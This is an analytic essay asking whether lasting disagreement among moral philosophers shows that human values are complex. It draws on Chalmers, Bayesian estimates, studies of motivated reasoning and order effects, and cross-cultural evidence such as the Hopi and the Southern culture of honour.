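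But the surveys overstate how divided philosophy is, because people seldom ask about matters they regard as settled. Ethics also has far more data than these other topics, since nearly everyone makes moral judgments every day and nobody has daily experience of whether numbers exist. A correct moral theory could therefore be easier to recognize than a correct theory of numbers, and a figure of 0.9 may be too high.

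### Why philosophers so rarely agree

Chalmers thinks philosophers keep disagreeing partly because their arguments nearly always have a premise that opponents can reject without giving up much else they believe. Philosophers often have no starting point as secure as the axioms of mathematics, which hardly anyone denies, or scientific observations, which others can repeat.

A critic may argue that utilitarianism requires pushing the man off the footbridge, that pushing him is wrong, and that utilitarianism is therefore false. A utilitarian can deny that pushing him is wrong or adopt two-level utilitarianism. On that view, people should usually follow ordinary moral rules because doing so has the best results, and should calculate consequences directly only when they have the time and knowledge to do it well. Chalmers thinks arguments like this usually lead to more sophisticated disagreement.

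Someone could therefore have found the correct short theory in 1789 and still have had no way to make opponents accept it. In the notation above, f could be nearly 1 while a remained small.

Of the seven deeper explanations Chalmers considers, the most popular among philosophers is that physics, psychology, linguistics and other subjects began as parts of philosophy and became separate fields once researchers had methods that could settle their questions. Philosophers were left with the questions that nobody could settle. This may explain philosophy's poor record, but not why ethics in particular remains unsettled. If someone had proved a moral theory by a new method, people might now study it in a different department, but they would still know the answer.

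Philosophers may also disagree because some questions have no objectively correct answer. Chalmers has some sympathy with this view of ethics. But what people care about could have a short description even if there are no moral facts. Philosophers might have missed that description because they were arguing about something else.

Some disputes may also be about words. If one philosopher calls an act wrong when it makes things worse and another calls it wrong when the agent deserves blame, they may disagree about whether a well-meant mistake is wrong even though they care about the same things. Chalmers thinks such disputes are common in debates about free will, but that many moral disputes would remain after everyone clarified their terms.

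Chalmers also considers the idea that philosophical theories are too far from the data for anyone to settle them. In ethics, the moral judgments people share may be too few to single out one theory. He worries that this explanation comes close to restating the problem, because scientists agree about the distant past and very small particles, which are also far from anything they can observe directly.

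The other explanations concern philosophers. Their profession may reward them for disagreeing, or they may be attached to their own theories. Human minds may also have a flaw that stops them from recognizing philosophical truths, perhaps because natural selection never favoured skill at philosophy. Chalmers replies that scientists have careers and attachments too, and that it is unclear why natural selection would have favoured skill at abstract mathematics either.

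He thinks all seven explanations may be partly right, but that even together they don't explain what is distinctive about philosophical questions. He mentions complexity only in a footnote, where he suspects that the messiness of social systems helps explain disagreement in the social sciences but is less relevant in philosophy. Since he is discussing philosophy as a whole, complexity could still be an additional cause of disagreement in ethics.

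Most of these causes would operate whether human values were simple or complex, and this weakens the evidence. Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance that some general feature of philosophy prevents agreement regardless of the subject. Otherwise, nonconvergence has probability 0.9 if values are complex and 0.2 if they are simple. Then:

nonconvergence if complex = 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.97

nonconvergence if simple = 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.76

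From even odds, the probability of complexity rises to 0.56. Without the general obstacle, it would have risen to 0.82.

Helton (2024), in *Viewpoint Convergence as a Philosophical Defect*, questions whether good philosophers would eventually agree. She imagines two large communities of philosophers that last for centuries or even millennia. Members of one broadly agree on the fundamental questions. For example, nearly all of them might think morality is wholly a matter of optimizing pleasure, and argue only about which version of this view to adopt. Members of the other never agree for long. Helton finds something wrong with the first community but sees no reason to think the second is defective.

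Helton considers whether this reaction is mistaken, and we fail to imagine what successful philosophy would look like. But she argues that this would support an unappealing view, that philosophers' present methods are too inadequate to succeed with any amount of effort. Both possibilities count against step 2. If Helton's reaction is right, excellent philosophers might have kept disagreeing even if values were simple. If philosophers' methods are that inadequate, they would probably have missed a simple theory or failed to recognize it.

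Her thesis applies only to some areas of philosophy, and she leaves open which ones. The first community may also seem wrong mainly because its members sound dogmatic. If a short theory predicted people's moral verdicts as reliably as astronomers predict eclipses, agreement on that theory would be no more suspicious than agreement about eclipses.

### Simple rules that are hard to find

A rule can be short and still very hard to discover. John von Neumann proposed a simple way to produce numbers that look random: take a four-digit number, square it, and keep the middle four digits. The square of 1234 is 01522756 when written with eight digits, so the next number is 5227. Repeating this gives 3215, 3362, 3030 and 1809. Someone who saw only the string 52273215336230301809 would have trouble guessing where it came from, even though a line or two of code can print it.

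That method is crude, and a determined person might work it out. The patterns in a modern generator's output are much harder to find. A good generator can turn a secret 128-bit starting number into millions of digits that look random. Someone who knew exactly how it worked and tried a trillion of the roughly 3.4 × 10^38 possible starting numbers every second would need about ten billion billion years to try them all. The digits have a short description, but almost nobody who looked for it would find it, so a failed search would be nearly as probable for these digits as for coin tosses.

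This is an extreme case, since nobody designed human values to hide a pattern. But a short moral theory could also be difficult to find because there are so many short theories. A vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10^30 strings of ten words. If a million people each considered a million of these, they would have covered one in a billion billion. Most of the strings are nonsense, and philosophers don't try them at random, but the right theory might need a concept that no philosopher has thought of yet.

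In the 2011 exchange, Dai similarly argued that failing to think of a simple utility function for a task is only weak evidence that none exists, because the number of utility functions short enough to write by hand is enormous. A critic had argued that even a machine for making cheeseburgers would need a lot of specific knowledge about people, since otherwise it might burn down the world or kill the neighbour's dog for meat. Dai suggested that a programmer could instead draw a boundary around the machine and penalize it if anything consequential except a cheeseburger crosses the line. This short rule still hides a difficulty, since the programmer would have to specify what counts as consequential.

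According to Chalmers, Peter van Inwagen argues that human beings are probably not intelligent enough to answer the big philosophical questions. He reasons that people have made too little progress to be far above the level of intelligence needed, and that it would be a remarkable coincidence if they were only just above it. Chalmers replies that people seem to be only just clever enough for a vast range of questions in science and mathematics, so the coincidence would not be so remarkable. If van Inwagen is right about ethics, f would be low even if the correct theory were short.

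Computer scientists recently learned how misleading a failed search can be. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true" can all hold at once. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the time needed to solve it must grow exponentially with the number of variables. According to Lance Fortnow's post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) on the blog Computational Complexity, two researchers introduced the hypothesis in 1999, and OpenAI refuted it with a faster algorithm in October 2026. Others posted simpler proofs within days. About two years earlier, Bill Gasarch, who writes the blog with Fortnow, had drafted a list of reasons to believe this and similar hypotheses. He recalls in his own post, *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), that one reason was that many people had looked for faster algorithms and found none. Of his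 four favourite hypotheses, three turned out to be false and one true.

Experts and students may also spend less time on a problem once they hear that it is hard, as the mathematician Andrew Sutherland told Scientific American. Philosophers could likewise spend less time looking for a simple moral theory if they decided that the search was hopeless.

The comparison has limits, because a computer can check a mathematical proof. Once someone had found the new algorithm, experts had little reason to keep disagreeing, so only f had been low. In ethics, philosophers might fail to find a short theory, or find it and fail to agree on it.

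### How defenders can reply

Defenders of the argument can point out that philosophers admire simplicity and have looked hardest for simple theories, the kind that could succeed if human values were simple. Philosophers have spent centuries testing rules built from ordinary ideas such as pleasure, desire and consent. If a one-sentence rule using only these ideas captured human values, someone would very probably have found it.

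This is a good reply, but it supports a narrower conclusion than step 4. Philosophers have searched the shortest theories much more thoroughly than theories a few pages long, and they have hardly begun to search theories that use unfamiliar concepts. A description of 5,000 bits would be very short compared with the billions of bits in a detailed model of the world, yet the record since Bentham is weak evidence about whether one exists.

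Defenders can also say that moral philosophers get plenty of hints when a theory is partly right. Someone searching for the starting number behind random-looking digits gets none, because a nearly correct number usually produces a completely wrong sequence. Utilitarianism, for example, gives the verdict most people accept about the switch, and its critics have identified in some detail where it goes wrong. If a short theory were correct, we might expect philosophers to build on these partial successes until they reached it. Instead, theories have often had to become longer to fit our moral judgments better, which is what we would expect if values were complex.

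Anyone who hears a new moral theory can also test it on a few cases within minutes, without special equipment, so a theory that gave everyone the answers they already found obvious might spread quickly. This is a reason to think *a* is fairly high for a theory of people's present judgments. It is a weaker reason for a theory of what people would endorse after reflection, because the correct theory might require them to give up verdicts they feel sure about. Most people would see those verdicts as counterexamples and reject the theory.

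Defenders of complexity most need new evidence about the values people would hold after reflection, because evolution gives less support to complexity there. Philosophers have reflected on morality more than almost anyone, and most have not ended up with simple values. In the 2020 survey, more than half favoured the view that several different things make a life go well. This is some evidence that reflection does not simplify values. But no philosopher has come close to considering every relevant argument, and Sidgwick and Ross revised their views in different directions after long and careful thought.

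A defender who relies mainly on evolution can accept that disagreement adds little to the case that people's present judgments are complex. The more ambitious claim is that disagreement shows that the values people would endorse after reflection are complex. This claim requires s to be low. In particular, philosophers must be likely to accept a correct theory even when it condemns something they enjoy or have built a career on defending.

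## Motivated reasoning and other distortions of moral judgment

People sometimes want a moral theory to be false. Someone who enjoys meat has a reason to hope that killing animals for food is permissible, and a philosopher who has defended deontology for thirty years has a reason to hope it survives the latest objection. If such motivated reasoning is common enough in ethics, people could share a few simple values and still argue about them indefinitely.

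Motivated reasoning is only one of the things that can distort people's judgment. Suppose a juror votes to acquit. She may have misheard a date, an honest error, and will probably change her mind when she sees the transcript. A lawyer's choice of words may have swayed her, which is a framing effect. She may be lenient by temperament and inclined to acquit anybody. But if the defendant is her friend, she has a motive to reach this particular verdict, and she may look for faults in the prosecution's evidence that she would overlook in the defence's.

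According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Thomas Nagel and Russ Shafer-Landau suggest that self-interest helps explain why people disagree more in ethics than in fields where they have less at stake. For example, someone can accept a theorem about prime numbers without having to give up money or meat. Philosophers usually offer this explanation to defend the existence of moral facts, but one could equally use it to defend the claim that human values are simple.

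### Choosing a principle to suit the case

In *The motivated use of moral principles*, Uhlmann, Pizarro and colleagues (2009) tested whether people pick moral principles to support conclusions they already favour. They first asked 238 students which facts about a victim should affect whether it is acceptable to harm that person for a greater good. Eighty-seven per cent said race should not matter, and the same proportion said nationality should not.

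In one experiment, 88 students read a version of the footbridge case in which someone throws a large man in front of a trolley to save 100 people trapped in a bus. For half the students, the man was named Tyrone Payton and the 100 people were members of the New York Philharmonic. For the other half, he was named Chip Ellsworth III and they were members of the Harlem Jazz Orchestra. The researchers expected students to assume that Tyrone was black and Chip was white. Students rated the sacrifice and some general principles, such as that a few innocent people must sometimes die for a greater good. The more liberal students supported sacrifice more strongly when the victim was Chip, while the name made no reliable difference among the more conservative students.

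A second experiment, with 176 students and members of the public, changed only the name of an injured man thrown off an overcrowded lifeboat. Liberals again accepted the sacrifice more readily when the man was named Chip. Of the members of the public, 92 per cent said they would have answered the same way if the man had been of another race.

In an experiment about the Iraq war, 144 students read about an attack whose planners foresaw that civilians might die. Conservatives were more willing to accept the deaths when Americans killed Iraqi civilians than when Iraqi insurgents killed American civilians, while liberals showed no reliable difference.

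To test whether the liberals really believed that race matters in such cases, the researchers gave 38 students both the Tyrone and the Chip versions. Someone who thought race relevant should have answered the two differently, but the students' answers to the second version almost exactly matched their answers to the first (a correlation of 0.98). All of them wrote that race should not count. The first name they saw seems to have influenced which principle they endorsed, and they then applied it consistently.

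These effects are modest. Expressed as correlations, the effect of politics on how people responded to the victim's identity was about 0.24 in the trolley experiment, 0.16 in the lifeboat experiment and 0.22 in the Iraq experiment. Several results only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance. The analysis of the 38 students also seems to have treated each student's two nearly identical sets of answers as independent, which would make the result look stronger than it was.

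In the last experiment, 92 students unscrambled sentences containing words about either patriotism or multiculturalism. Those given the patriotic words were then more accepting of Iraqi civilian deaths, averaging 4.17 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.59 for the multiculturalism group. Psychologists have often failed to reproduce the effects of such subtle prompts, so this result deserves less weight than the others.

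There seems to be no published direct replication of these experiments. In *Data from a pre-publication independent replication initiative*, 25 research groups tried to reproduce ten other findings about moral judgment from a single laboratory. Some were reproduced, some were not, and some varied between cultures. It is therefore reasonable to believe that people sometimes choose principles to suit a case, but not to rely on the exact size of the effect.

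None of the students stood to gain from Tyrone's survival. The researchers attribute the result to liberals' strong aversion to racial prejudice. That aversion is itself a moral concern, so one of the students' values may have distorted how they applied a moral principle.

### Fitting the facts to the verdict

A person who thinks the death penalty is wrong in itself faces a conflict if it also saves lives by deterring murder. Liu and Ditto (2013), in *What Dilemma?*, argue that people often escape such conflicts by adjusting their beliefs about the consequences, in this case by coming to believe that executions don't deter murder. According to Pacific Standard's *Red ‘Facts,’ Blue ‘Facts’*, the tendency was stronger among people who had firm moral convictions and thought themselves well informed.

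A link between moral and factual beliefs could also arise because facts shaped people's moral views. In *Motivated Political Reasoning*, Barron, Becker and Huck tested whether values influence factual beliefs, using a preregistered experiment with a nationally representative sample of 1,500 Americans. They found that values did, and that the effect depended on people's existing political leanings. But people did not distort their beliefs when they had a financial incentive to do so.

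That last result is hard to explain by self-interest, since moral values had a detectable effect and money did not. If differences in values push people towards different factual beliefs, motivated reasoning can widen a moral disagreement, but something else must have started it.

### Order effects in professional philosophers

Years of training in noticing bad arguments may not make philosophers better than other people at resisting irrelevant influences. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) varied the order of moral cases and found order effects of about the same size in philosophers as in other people. People who saw the footbridge case first were more likely to object to throwing the switch, a pattern that later appeared in the 2020 survey.

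The philosophers also answered a question about the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good result than as a foreseen side effect. The doctrine offers a reason to treat the two trolley cases differently. Schwitzgebel (2012), in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, reports that 62 per cent of philosophers endorsed it after seeing the switch case first, but only 46 per cent after seeing the footbridge case first. When the order of a second pair of cases favoured the same answer, the figures were 70 and 28 per cent. Among people with doctorates and expertise in ethics, they were 62 and 29 per cent.

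Schwitzgebel concluded that many philosophers judged the cases first and then chose a principle to justify their verdicts. Nobody has a stake in which trolley case comes first, so this isn't motivated reasoning in the sense of protecting something one wants. But if philosophers do work this way, we may learn little from the principles they defend about what produced their verdicts.

Three years later, Schwitzgebel and Cushman repeated the test with 497 people who had graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects (*Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*). Participants rated actions from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). The average rating for throwing the switch was 3.2 (slightly good) when that case came first and 4.2 (slightly bad) when it came second. Among professors specializing in ethics, 26 per cent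 gave the two trolley cases the same rating when the switch came first, compared with 56 per cent when it came second.

The same study tested for a framing effect. In one case, a disease would kill 800 people, and some participants chose between saving 200 for certain and taking a one-in-four chance of saving everyone. Others read the same options described by how many people would die. Among philosophers, 32 per cent took the gamble when the first such case they saw was worded in terms of lives saved, and 79 per cent when it was worded in terms of deaths. The figures for non-philosophers were 43 and 83 per cent.

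Half the participants had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering each question and were told to consider other versions of the case and arguments on both sides. They took about twice as long as the others, but the order and framing effects were no smaller. Philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion about the trolley problem were no less susceptible to these effects. A guest post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, says that later work has confirmed the order effects.

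We can be fairly confident that the order of cases changes philosophers' verdicts about trolleys, but much less confident that their principles change to match. In the second study, 59 per cent of philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect when the switch case came first and 62 per cent when it came second, which is no real difference. But the study was not an exact repeat, because it included different cases and asked half the participants to reflect. Only 66 philosophers answered under conditions close to the original, too few to settle the matter.

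Order effects that vary from person to person would add noise to philosophers' verdicts without necessarily producing lasting schools of thought, but an order that everyone shares could mislead the whole profession. In a comment on Schwitzgebel's post, the philosopher Mike Otsuka suggested this may have happened with Thomson's looping track case. Philosophers first met that case alongside the ordinary switch case, and most came to think that turning the trolley was permissible. Otsuka showed undergraduates a footbridge-style case and then a looping case of his own, and most of those who gave an opinion said killing the one person would be wrong in both. Schwitzgebel replied that he and Cushman had taken a preliminary look at published papers and found no strong relationship between the order of the cases and the author's conclusions.

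### Temperament

The psychologist and philosopher William James thought that a philosopher's temperament biases him more strongly than any of his arguments do. In *The psychology of philosophy*, Yaden and Anderson tested this by giving 314 philosophers, 264 of them professors, the questions from the 2009 PhilPapers survey and measures that included personality and well-being. They found little or no evidence that personality predicts philosophical views.

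As the researchers had predicted, philosophers who were more interested in numbers were more likely to be consequentialists. The correlation was 0.22, which accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in support for the theory. Philosophers' ratings of their own skill with numbers did not predict support for consequentialism, and neither did their scores on a short test of whether people stop to check an answer that seems obvious. Becoming a consequentialist might also make people more interested in numbers.

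The sample was small and the personality test had only two questions per trait, so Yaden and Anderson could have missed weak effects. There is some contrary evidence on the narrower question of free will. In *Persistent bias in expert judgments about free will and moral responsibility*, Schulz, Cokely and Feltz (2011) found that personality still affected the judgments of people with proven expertise in that debate.

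Byrd (2022), in *Great Minds Do Not Think Alike*, studied 1,299 philosophers and non-philosophers. Those who did better on tests of reflective thinking were more willing to sacrifice one person to save several. But most such links between reflection and philosophical views disappeared after Byrd controlled for education, personality, age and other differences. The links that remained were with views about God, science and the meaning of proper names.

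If people's moral theories simply expressed their personalities, these studies should have found stronger links. In *The prejudices of philosophers*, Yaden and Anderson say they do not doubt that philosophers reach their views mostly through impartial analysis of arguments, though their survey did not measure this.

### Whether disagreement follows interests

If motivated reasoning explains most moral disagreement, people should tend to reject moral theories that go against their interests, and they should agree more when their interests aren't at stake. Training in careful reasoning should also reduce disagreement, unless it only makes people better at defending what they want to believe.

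The disagreement over meat fits this explanation. It was the most evenly divided practical question in the 2020 survey, and most people would have to change their diet if the critics of meat were right. But ethicists often accept conclusions that condemn common behaviour, including their own. *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (Schwitzgebel and Rust, 2011) compared 198 ethicists with 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other fields. Ethicists held somewhat stricter views about eating meat and giving to charity, but did not behave significantly better on any of the eight issues studied. On charity, the link between what people said was right and what they did was weakest among ethicists.

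Someone who adjusts their principles to excuse their conduct should end up with principles that match it. Many ethicists evidently do not adjust their principles this way, at least about charity. Bourget and Chalmers mention another survey in which 60 per cent of ethicists, but only 45 per cent of other philosophers, rated eating meat as morally bad. Perhaps studying ethics makes it harder to ignore an unwelcome argument, or perhaps people who already worry about animals are more likely to study ethics.

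Removing the stakes does not seem to produce agreement. Philosophers are divided over questions that don't affect anyone's income or diet, such as whether numbers exist and how to resolve Newcomb's problem. The 2020 survey also asked about a machine that destroys your body and builds an exact copy elsewhere out of new matter. Of the respondents, 35.2 per cent thought you would survive and 40.1 per cent thought you would die. Respondents also split, 27.2 to 38.2 per cent, between two theories of time that disagree about whether the present is special in a way that past and future are not.

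People can have a personal stake in which moral theory they accept. Utilitarianism may require well-off people to give away much of what they earn, so they have a motive to resist it. But it is hard to see what a deontologist would gain by rejecting virtue ethics. Philosophers who have published a defence of a theory have a reputation to protect, but this doesn't explain why they chose different theories in the first place.

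People's interests also differ. A vegetarian has nothing to lose from a theory that condemns eating meat, and someone with no savings has little to fear from one that requires the rich to give. If a short theory were correct and self-interest were the main obstacle to accepting it, we might expect it to be widely accepted among the people it doesn't threaten, but no such group has settled on one theory.

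Philosophical training also seems to do little to reduce bias or disagreement. Philosophers are as vulnerable to order effects as other people, and specialists in normative ethics agree with one another only somewhat more than other philosophers do. However, this does little to show whether moral disagreement comes from distorted judgment or from the complexity of human values, since we would expect the same results if values were complex.

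### How motivated reasoning bears on complexity

Motivated reasoning weakens the argument from disagreement by making philosophers less likely to accept a correct theory. Suppose there is a 0.9 chance that someone would have found a short theory if one existed, and a 0.9 chance that impartial philosophers would then have accepted it. The probability of nonconvergence if values are simple is then 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19. If we start from even odds and use the earlier figure of 0.95 for nonconvergence if values are complex, the disagreement raises the probability of complexity to 0.83. If motivated reasoning reduces the chance of acceptance to 0.5, the probability of nonconvergence if values are simple rises to 0.55, and the disagreement raises the probability of complexity to only 0.63.

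But motivated reasoning is also easier for someone with many values. If pleasure is all that matters, a person who wants to break a promise has to argue that breaking it would produce more pleasure. With Ross's seven duties, the same person can look for any duty that supports breaking it. Suppose each duty is equally likely to favour either side, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them supports a given conclusion is:

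1 − (1/2)^7 = 127/128, or about 99 per cent

With only one duty, the chance would be 50 per cent. The two explanations can therefore both be true, and each can reinforce the other. People's motives may keep a disagreement going because their values give them so many respectable arguments.

How easily people can choose a principle to fit the conclusion they want depends on how loosely they rank their values. Someone with two simple principles and no rule for choosing between them could do it more easily than someone with seven duties and an exact rule for weighing them, even though that rule might take thousands of pages to write down. The students in the trolley experiment needed only two principles, that saving more lives is better and that killing innocent people is wrong. Flexible use of principles is therefore some evidence that people have several values without a fixed ranking, but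 weak evidence that those values have a long description.

Motivated reasoning can also make values look simpler than they are. Liu, Wojcik and Ditto argue in *Moral Coherence Processes and Denial of Moral Complexity* that people often deny that a choice has any moral downside and adjust their factual beliefs accordingly. Someone who believes that the death penalty is both wrong and useless never has to say how many lives it would need to save for them to accept it. Their stated opinions would suggest a simple rule against executions, even if they would make an exception to save a million people.

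### Deciding what counts as a distortion

Calling an influence on moral judgment a distortion assumes that we can tell distortions from values. By one test, an influence is a distortion if the person would disown it on learning about it. The order of questions is an easy case, because hardly anyone thinks it should affect whether an act is judged right. Uhlmann and colleagues used a similar test when they asked students in advance whether race should matter.

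The test is less helpful with emotions. In the second of Schwitzgebel and Cushman's studies, some participants read about pushing a man into the trolley's path by hand, and others about dropping him through a trapdoor with a lever. On a scale where 7 was extremely bad, pushing him was rated 5.3 on average and dropping him 4.5. But when asked whether harming one person to help several is better or worse if done face to face, about three in five participants said it makes no difference. To them, the stronger reaction to pushing looks like a distortion. Others may feel that someone who can push a stranger to his death has overcome a reluctance that ought to have stopped him.

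The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers such as Peter Singer commonly treat emotion as a distorting influence on moral beliefs. But emotions sometimes help people think, and Martha Nussbaum, among others, gives them a role in knowledge. A person who felt nothing at the sight of a suffering child might overlook a reason to help.

Self-interest also makes it hard to distinguish biases from values. A mother has an obvious motive to argue that she may spend money on her daughter's education when it could save several strangers' lives. She also loves her daughter, and most people would say she values that love for its own sake. An observer who sees only how she spends the money can't easily tell whether her choice reflects the bias or the value.

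People disagree about whether moral motives should influence factual beliefs. Suppose the evidence suggests that your friend committed a crime, but you feel you owe it to him to believe he is innocent. *Morality justifies motivated reasoning in the folk ethics of belief* reports three studies in which people treated moral considerations like this as legitimate grounds for a belief that the evidence did not support. People who think this way would not give up the belief on being told that loyalty had influenced it.

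Human values can look simple or complex depending on what we count as a distortion. A utilitarian may dismiss horror at pushing the man in the footbridge case, loyalty to friends and special concern for one's own children as biases, leaving only a concern for everyone's pleasure and pain. W. D. Ross would keep much of what the utilitarian dismisses. If each then describes the values people would have after reflection, free of distortion, the utilitarian's description will be shorter, partly because the utilitarian has already excluded more values as biases.

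To describe the values people would hold after reflection, we would need an agreed list of what distorts moral judgment, and philosophers don't have one. According to the encyclopedia's entry, revised in March 2026, confident estimates of how much moral disagreement would survive ideal conditions may be premature until philosophers agree on such a list.

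## Different circumstances or different values: evidence across societies

Even unbiased people can reach opposite verdicts if they live in different conditions. Suppose everyone follows the same rule about people who wrong them, which is to retaliate when the expected loss this prevents is greater than the cost of fighting. If L is the size of the loss, p the probability that retaliating prevents it, and c the cost of fighting:

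retaliate if p × L > c

A herder could lose all his animals in one night. If retaliating has a 0.5 chance of preventing a loss of 10 and fighting would cause a loss of 2, he retaliates because the expected loss prevented is 5. Thieves can't carry off a farmer's field, so a farmer might prevent a loss of only 1, and he doesn't retaliate even if he is certain it would work. A second herder has just as many animals as the first but thinks revenge seldom deters anyone. He puts the chance of preventing the loss at 0.1, so he expects to prevent a loss of only 1 and doesn't retaliate.

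These three people follow the same moral rule and act differently only because their circumstances and beliefs differ, though a visitor who recorded only their actions might conclude that they had different moral codes. Those circumstances and beliefs belong in a model of the world, and someone who has that model needs only one line to specify the rule. Disagreement of this kind is therefore no evidence that human values are complex.

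### One principle in many conditions

David Hume defended a similar explanation of moral diversity in the eighteenth century. He thought people everywhere approve of qualities that are useful or agreeable to themselves or to others. He compared moral codes to the Rhine and the Rhone, which rise in the same mountain but flow in different directions because the ground slopes differently. *The Humean Approach to Moral Diversity* (Collier, 2013) sets out Hume's explanation and applies it to recent examples.

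Hume traced three moral verdicts from Athens and France to familiar concerns, each combined with unusual conditions or a doubtful belief. Some ancient Athenians left unwanted infants to die, and Hume imagined a father explaining that he did it out of love, because the poverty the child would inherit was worse than a death it could not fear. French gentlemen fought duels over insults and defended the practice by saying it made people polite. The Athenians praised the killing of tyrants because they thought it protected liberty, though Hume believed history had proved them wrong.

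But Hume made up the father's speech, and real people may invent such reasons afterwards to excuse doing what they wanted. An observer who can assign any belief to strangers can also make almost any custom fit almost any principle. The explanation is therefore convincing only with separate evidence that people held those beliefs or lived in those conditions.

John Mackie considered this reply to his argument against moral facts. He accepted that shared principles could produce different rules in different conditions, as they might with polygamy. But according to Mizzoni's *Moral Realism, Objective Values And J.L. Mackie*, he thought the reply only partly worked, because people judge not only by general principles but also by an immediate response, their "moral sense", which varies. He gave the example of monogamy, which he thought people approve of because they live monogamously, rather than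 the other way round.

If Mackie was right, a short principle and a description of present conditions would not be enough to predict people's present judgments. We would also need to know how they grew up. They might give up some of what they learned if they reflected on where it came from.

Circumstances explain much less of the disagreement among philosophers. Two colleagues in the same department usually live in similar conditions, yet one may be a deontologist and the other a consequentialist. Thought experiments also give everyone the same facts. In the footbridge case, everyone is told that pushing the man will save five people, so those who disagree about pushing him are not applying one rule to different facts, unless some of them doubt that a man could stop a trolley.

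### Brandt and the Hopi

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a moral disagreement radical if it would persist even in ideal circumstances. If many disagreements are radical, people's values differ even after reflection, and no single specification of those values will fit everyone.

*As a Matter of Fact* (Doris and Stich, 2005) describes the philosopher Richard Brandt's test, which asks what someone would think if they were impartial, fully informed and vividly aware of the relevant facts, and free from abnormal states of mind such as insanity, exhaustion or depression. Anthropologists had reported many differences in moral outlook, but their reports seldom showed whether people also disagreed about the facts. So in the 1940s Brandt went to Hopi reservations in the American Southwest and asked people why they held their moral views.

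In Brandt's best-known example, Hopi children sometimes caught birds, tied them to strings and played with them so roughly that few survived for long. One informant told him that nobody objected. Brandt looked for a factual belief that would explain this and found none. The Hopi did not think that animals were unable to feel pain or that they were rewarded after death. If anything, they regarded animals as closer to human beings than most white Americans did. He concluded that the two groups had a basic difference of attitude.

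Collier gives two reasons for doubt. Brandt also recorded that Hopi adults often scolded children for treating birds this way, so it isn't clear that they approved. And the philosopher Michele Moody-Adams pointed out that non-Hopi Americans tolerate factory farms. The difference may therefore be smaller than it appears. Brandt himself warned that such ethnographic evidence leaves room for uncertainty. One practice that adults partly discouraged is a weak basis for a claim about what people would think under ideal conditions.

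### The culture of honour

More recently, philosophers have argued about white Americans in the South and the North. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen (1996) held that the South has a culture of honour, in which an insulted man must respond forcefully or lose his reputation. They traced it to settlers from herding regions of Britain, where the authorities could not reliably stop theft and a reputation for revenge helped protect a herd. Herding has since largely disappeared from the South, and the police are widely available.

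Doris and Stich describe several kinds of evidence that the attitudes survive:

- White men in the South were more likely than those elsewhere to be involved in killings that grew out of arguments, but not in killings during robberies and other felonies.
- In surveys, white Southerners were more likely to call violence "extremely justified" in response to various affronts. Collier reports that they were almost twice as likely to do so as people in the rural Midwest.
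- Nisbett and Cohen sent employers letters from an invented job applicant. In one version he had killed a man who boasted in a bar of sleeping with his fiancée, and in the other he had stolen a car when his family needed money. Among 112 replies, Southern employers were more sympathetic than Northern ones to the killer, but not to the thief.
- In a laboratory experiment, a man bumped into white male students in a corridor and swore at them. Levels of cortisol, a hormone associated with stress, and of testosterone rose much more in Southerners than in Northerners.

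Doris and Stich argue that this disagreement would probably survive Brandt's test. Southerners can be impartial about honour, since they would allow other men in the same position to respond violently too. Both groups know what happened in the stories and agree that the insults are insults. Neither group shows any sign of reasoning worse than the other. Doris and Stich call their conclusion tentative and accept that Southerners might change their minds if they became vividly aware of how much violence the code causes.

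Collier replies that the two groups do disagree about facts. When Nisbett and Cohen questioned participants afterwards, Southerners tended to think that an insult affected their own reputation, while Northerners thought it reflected only on the person who delivered it. Southerners were also more likely to expect a man to lose standing if he did not show toughness. Under the rule above, a Southerner who expects fighting to have a 0.5 chance of preventing a social loss of 6 should fight if the fight itself brings a loss of 2, and a Northerner who expects no social loss should not.

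This may explain why one man fights, but not why his neighbours would think less of him if he didn't. If they despise men who back down, they value honour themselves. Collier answers that Southerners also believe the code keeps order, as the French believed duels did. He adds that attitudes to violence in the South have weakened over time, as we would expect if an old code were slowly adjusting to new conditions.

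Others question what the studies measured. Fitzpatrick (2014), in *Moral Realism, Moral Disagreement, and Moral Psychology*, reports an objection from Brian Leiter, and from Ben Fraser and Marc Hauser, that Southerners may only be more willing to forgive violence, or may think it more permissible. An employer can feel sorry for a man who killed someone in a fight and still think he acted wrongly. Fitzpatrick's own objection is that most everyday moral judgments are fast intuitions rather than the result of deliberation. The people in these studies had probably not reached reflective equilibrium, so the studies can't show whether they would still disagree if they did.

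*What Should Realists Say About Honor Cultures?* interprets honour as a set of rules for competing over prestige, and rejects the idea that it began as a way of deterring theft. On this account, honour codes differ more deeply from liberal ones than Nisbett and Cohen supposed. But even outsiders can find honour morally plausible in some settings, so the article concludes that there are several genuine values, not that there are no moral facts.

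There is good evidence that Southerners and Northerners differed in their present judgments. The evidence is much weaker on what they would think after reflection, because nobody has put either group through anything like Brandt's test. It also shows little about description length, since adding a single weight for honour to an otherwise shared set of values could specify this difference.

### Ranking the same values differently

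Another test uses Philippa Foot's case of a judge who can prevent a deadly riot only by framing an innocent man. Kaiping Peng and colleagues gave a similar story to Chinese undergraduates and to American undergraduates of European descent, in a study that Doris and his co-authors reported before it was published. The Americans tended to say the authorities were wrong to frame the man, while the Chinese students tended to say they were right. The researchers also asked factual questions, such as whether the man would suffer and whether the riots would cause pain, and found no significant differences between the groups.

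This rules out some factual explanations, but the students may still have had the same basic values. The Chinese students tended to hold the townspeople responsible for the man's punishment, which Fitzpatrick takes as a sign that they too cared about what happened to him. Collier thinks the two groups ranked the individual and the community differently. Hume had allowed for such a difference in ranking. He thought the French preferred easy company between men and women, while the Greeks preferred strict fidelity, and that each had given up something good.

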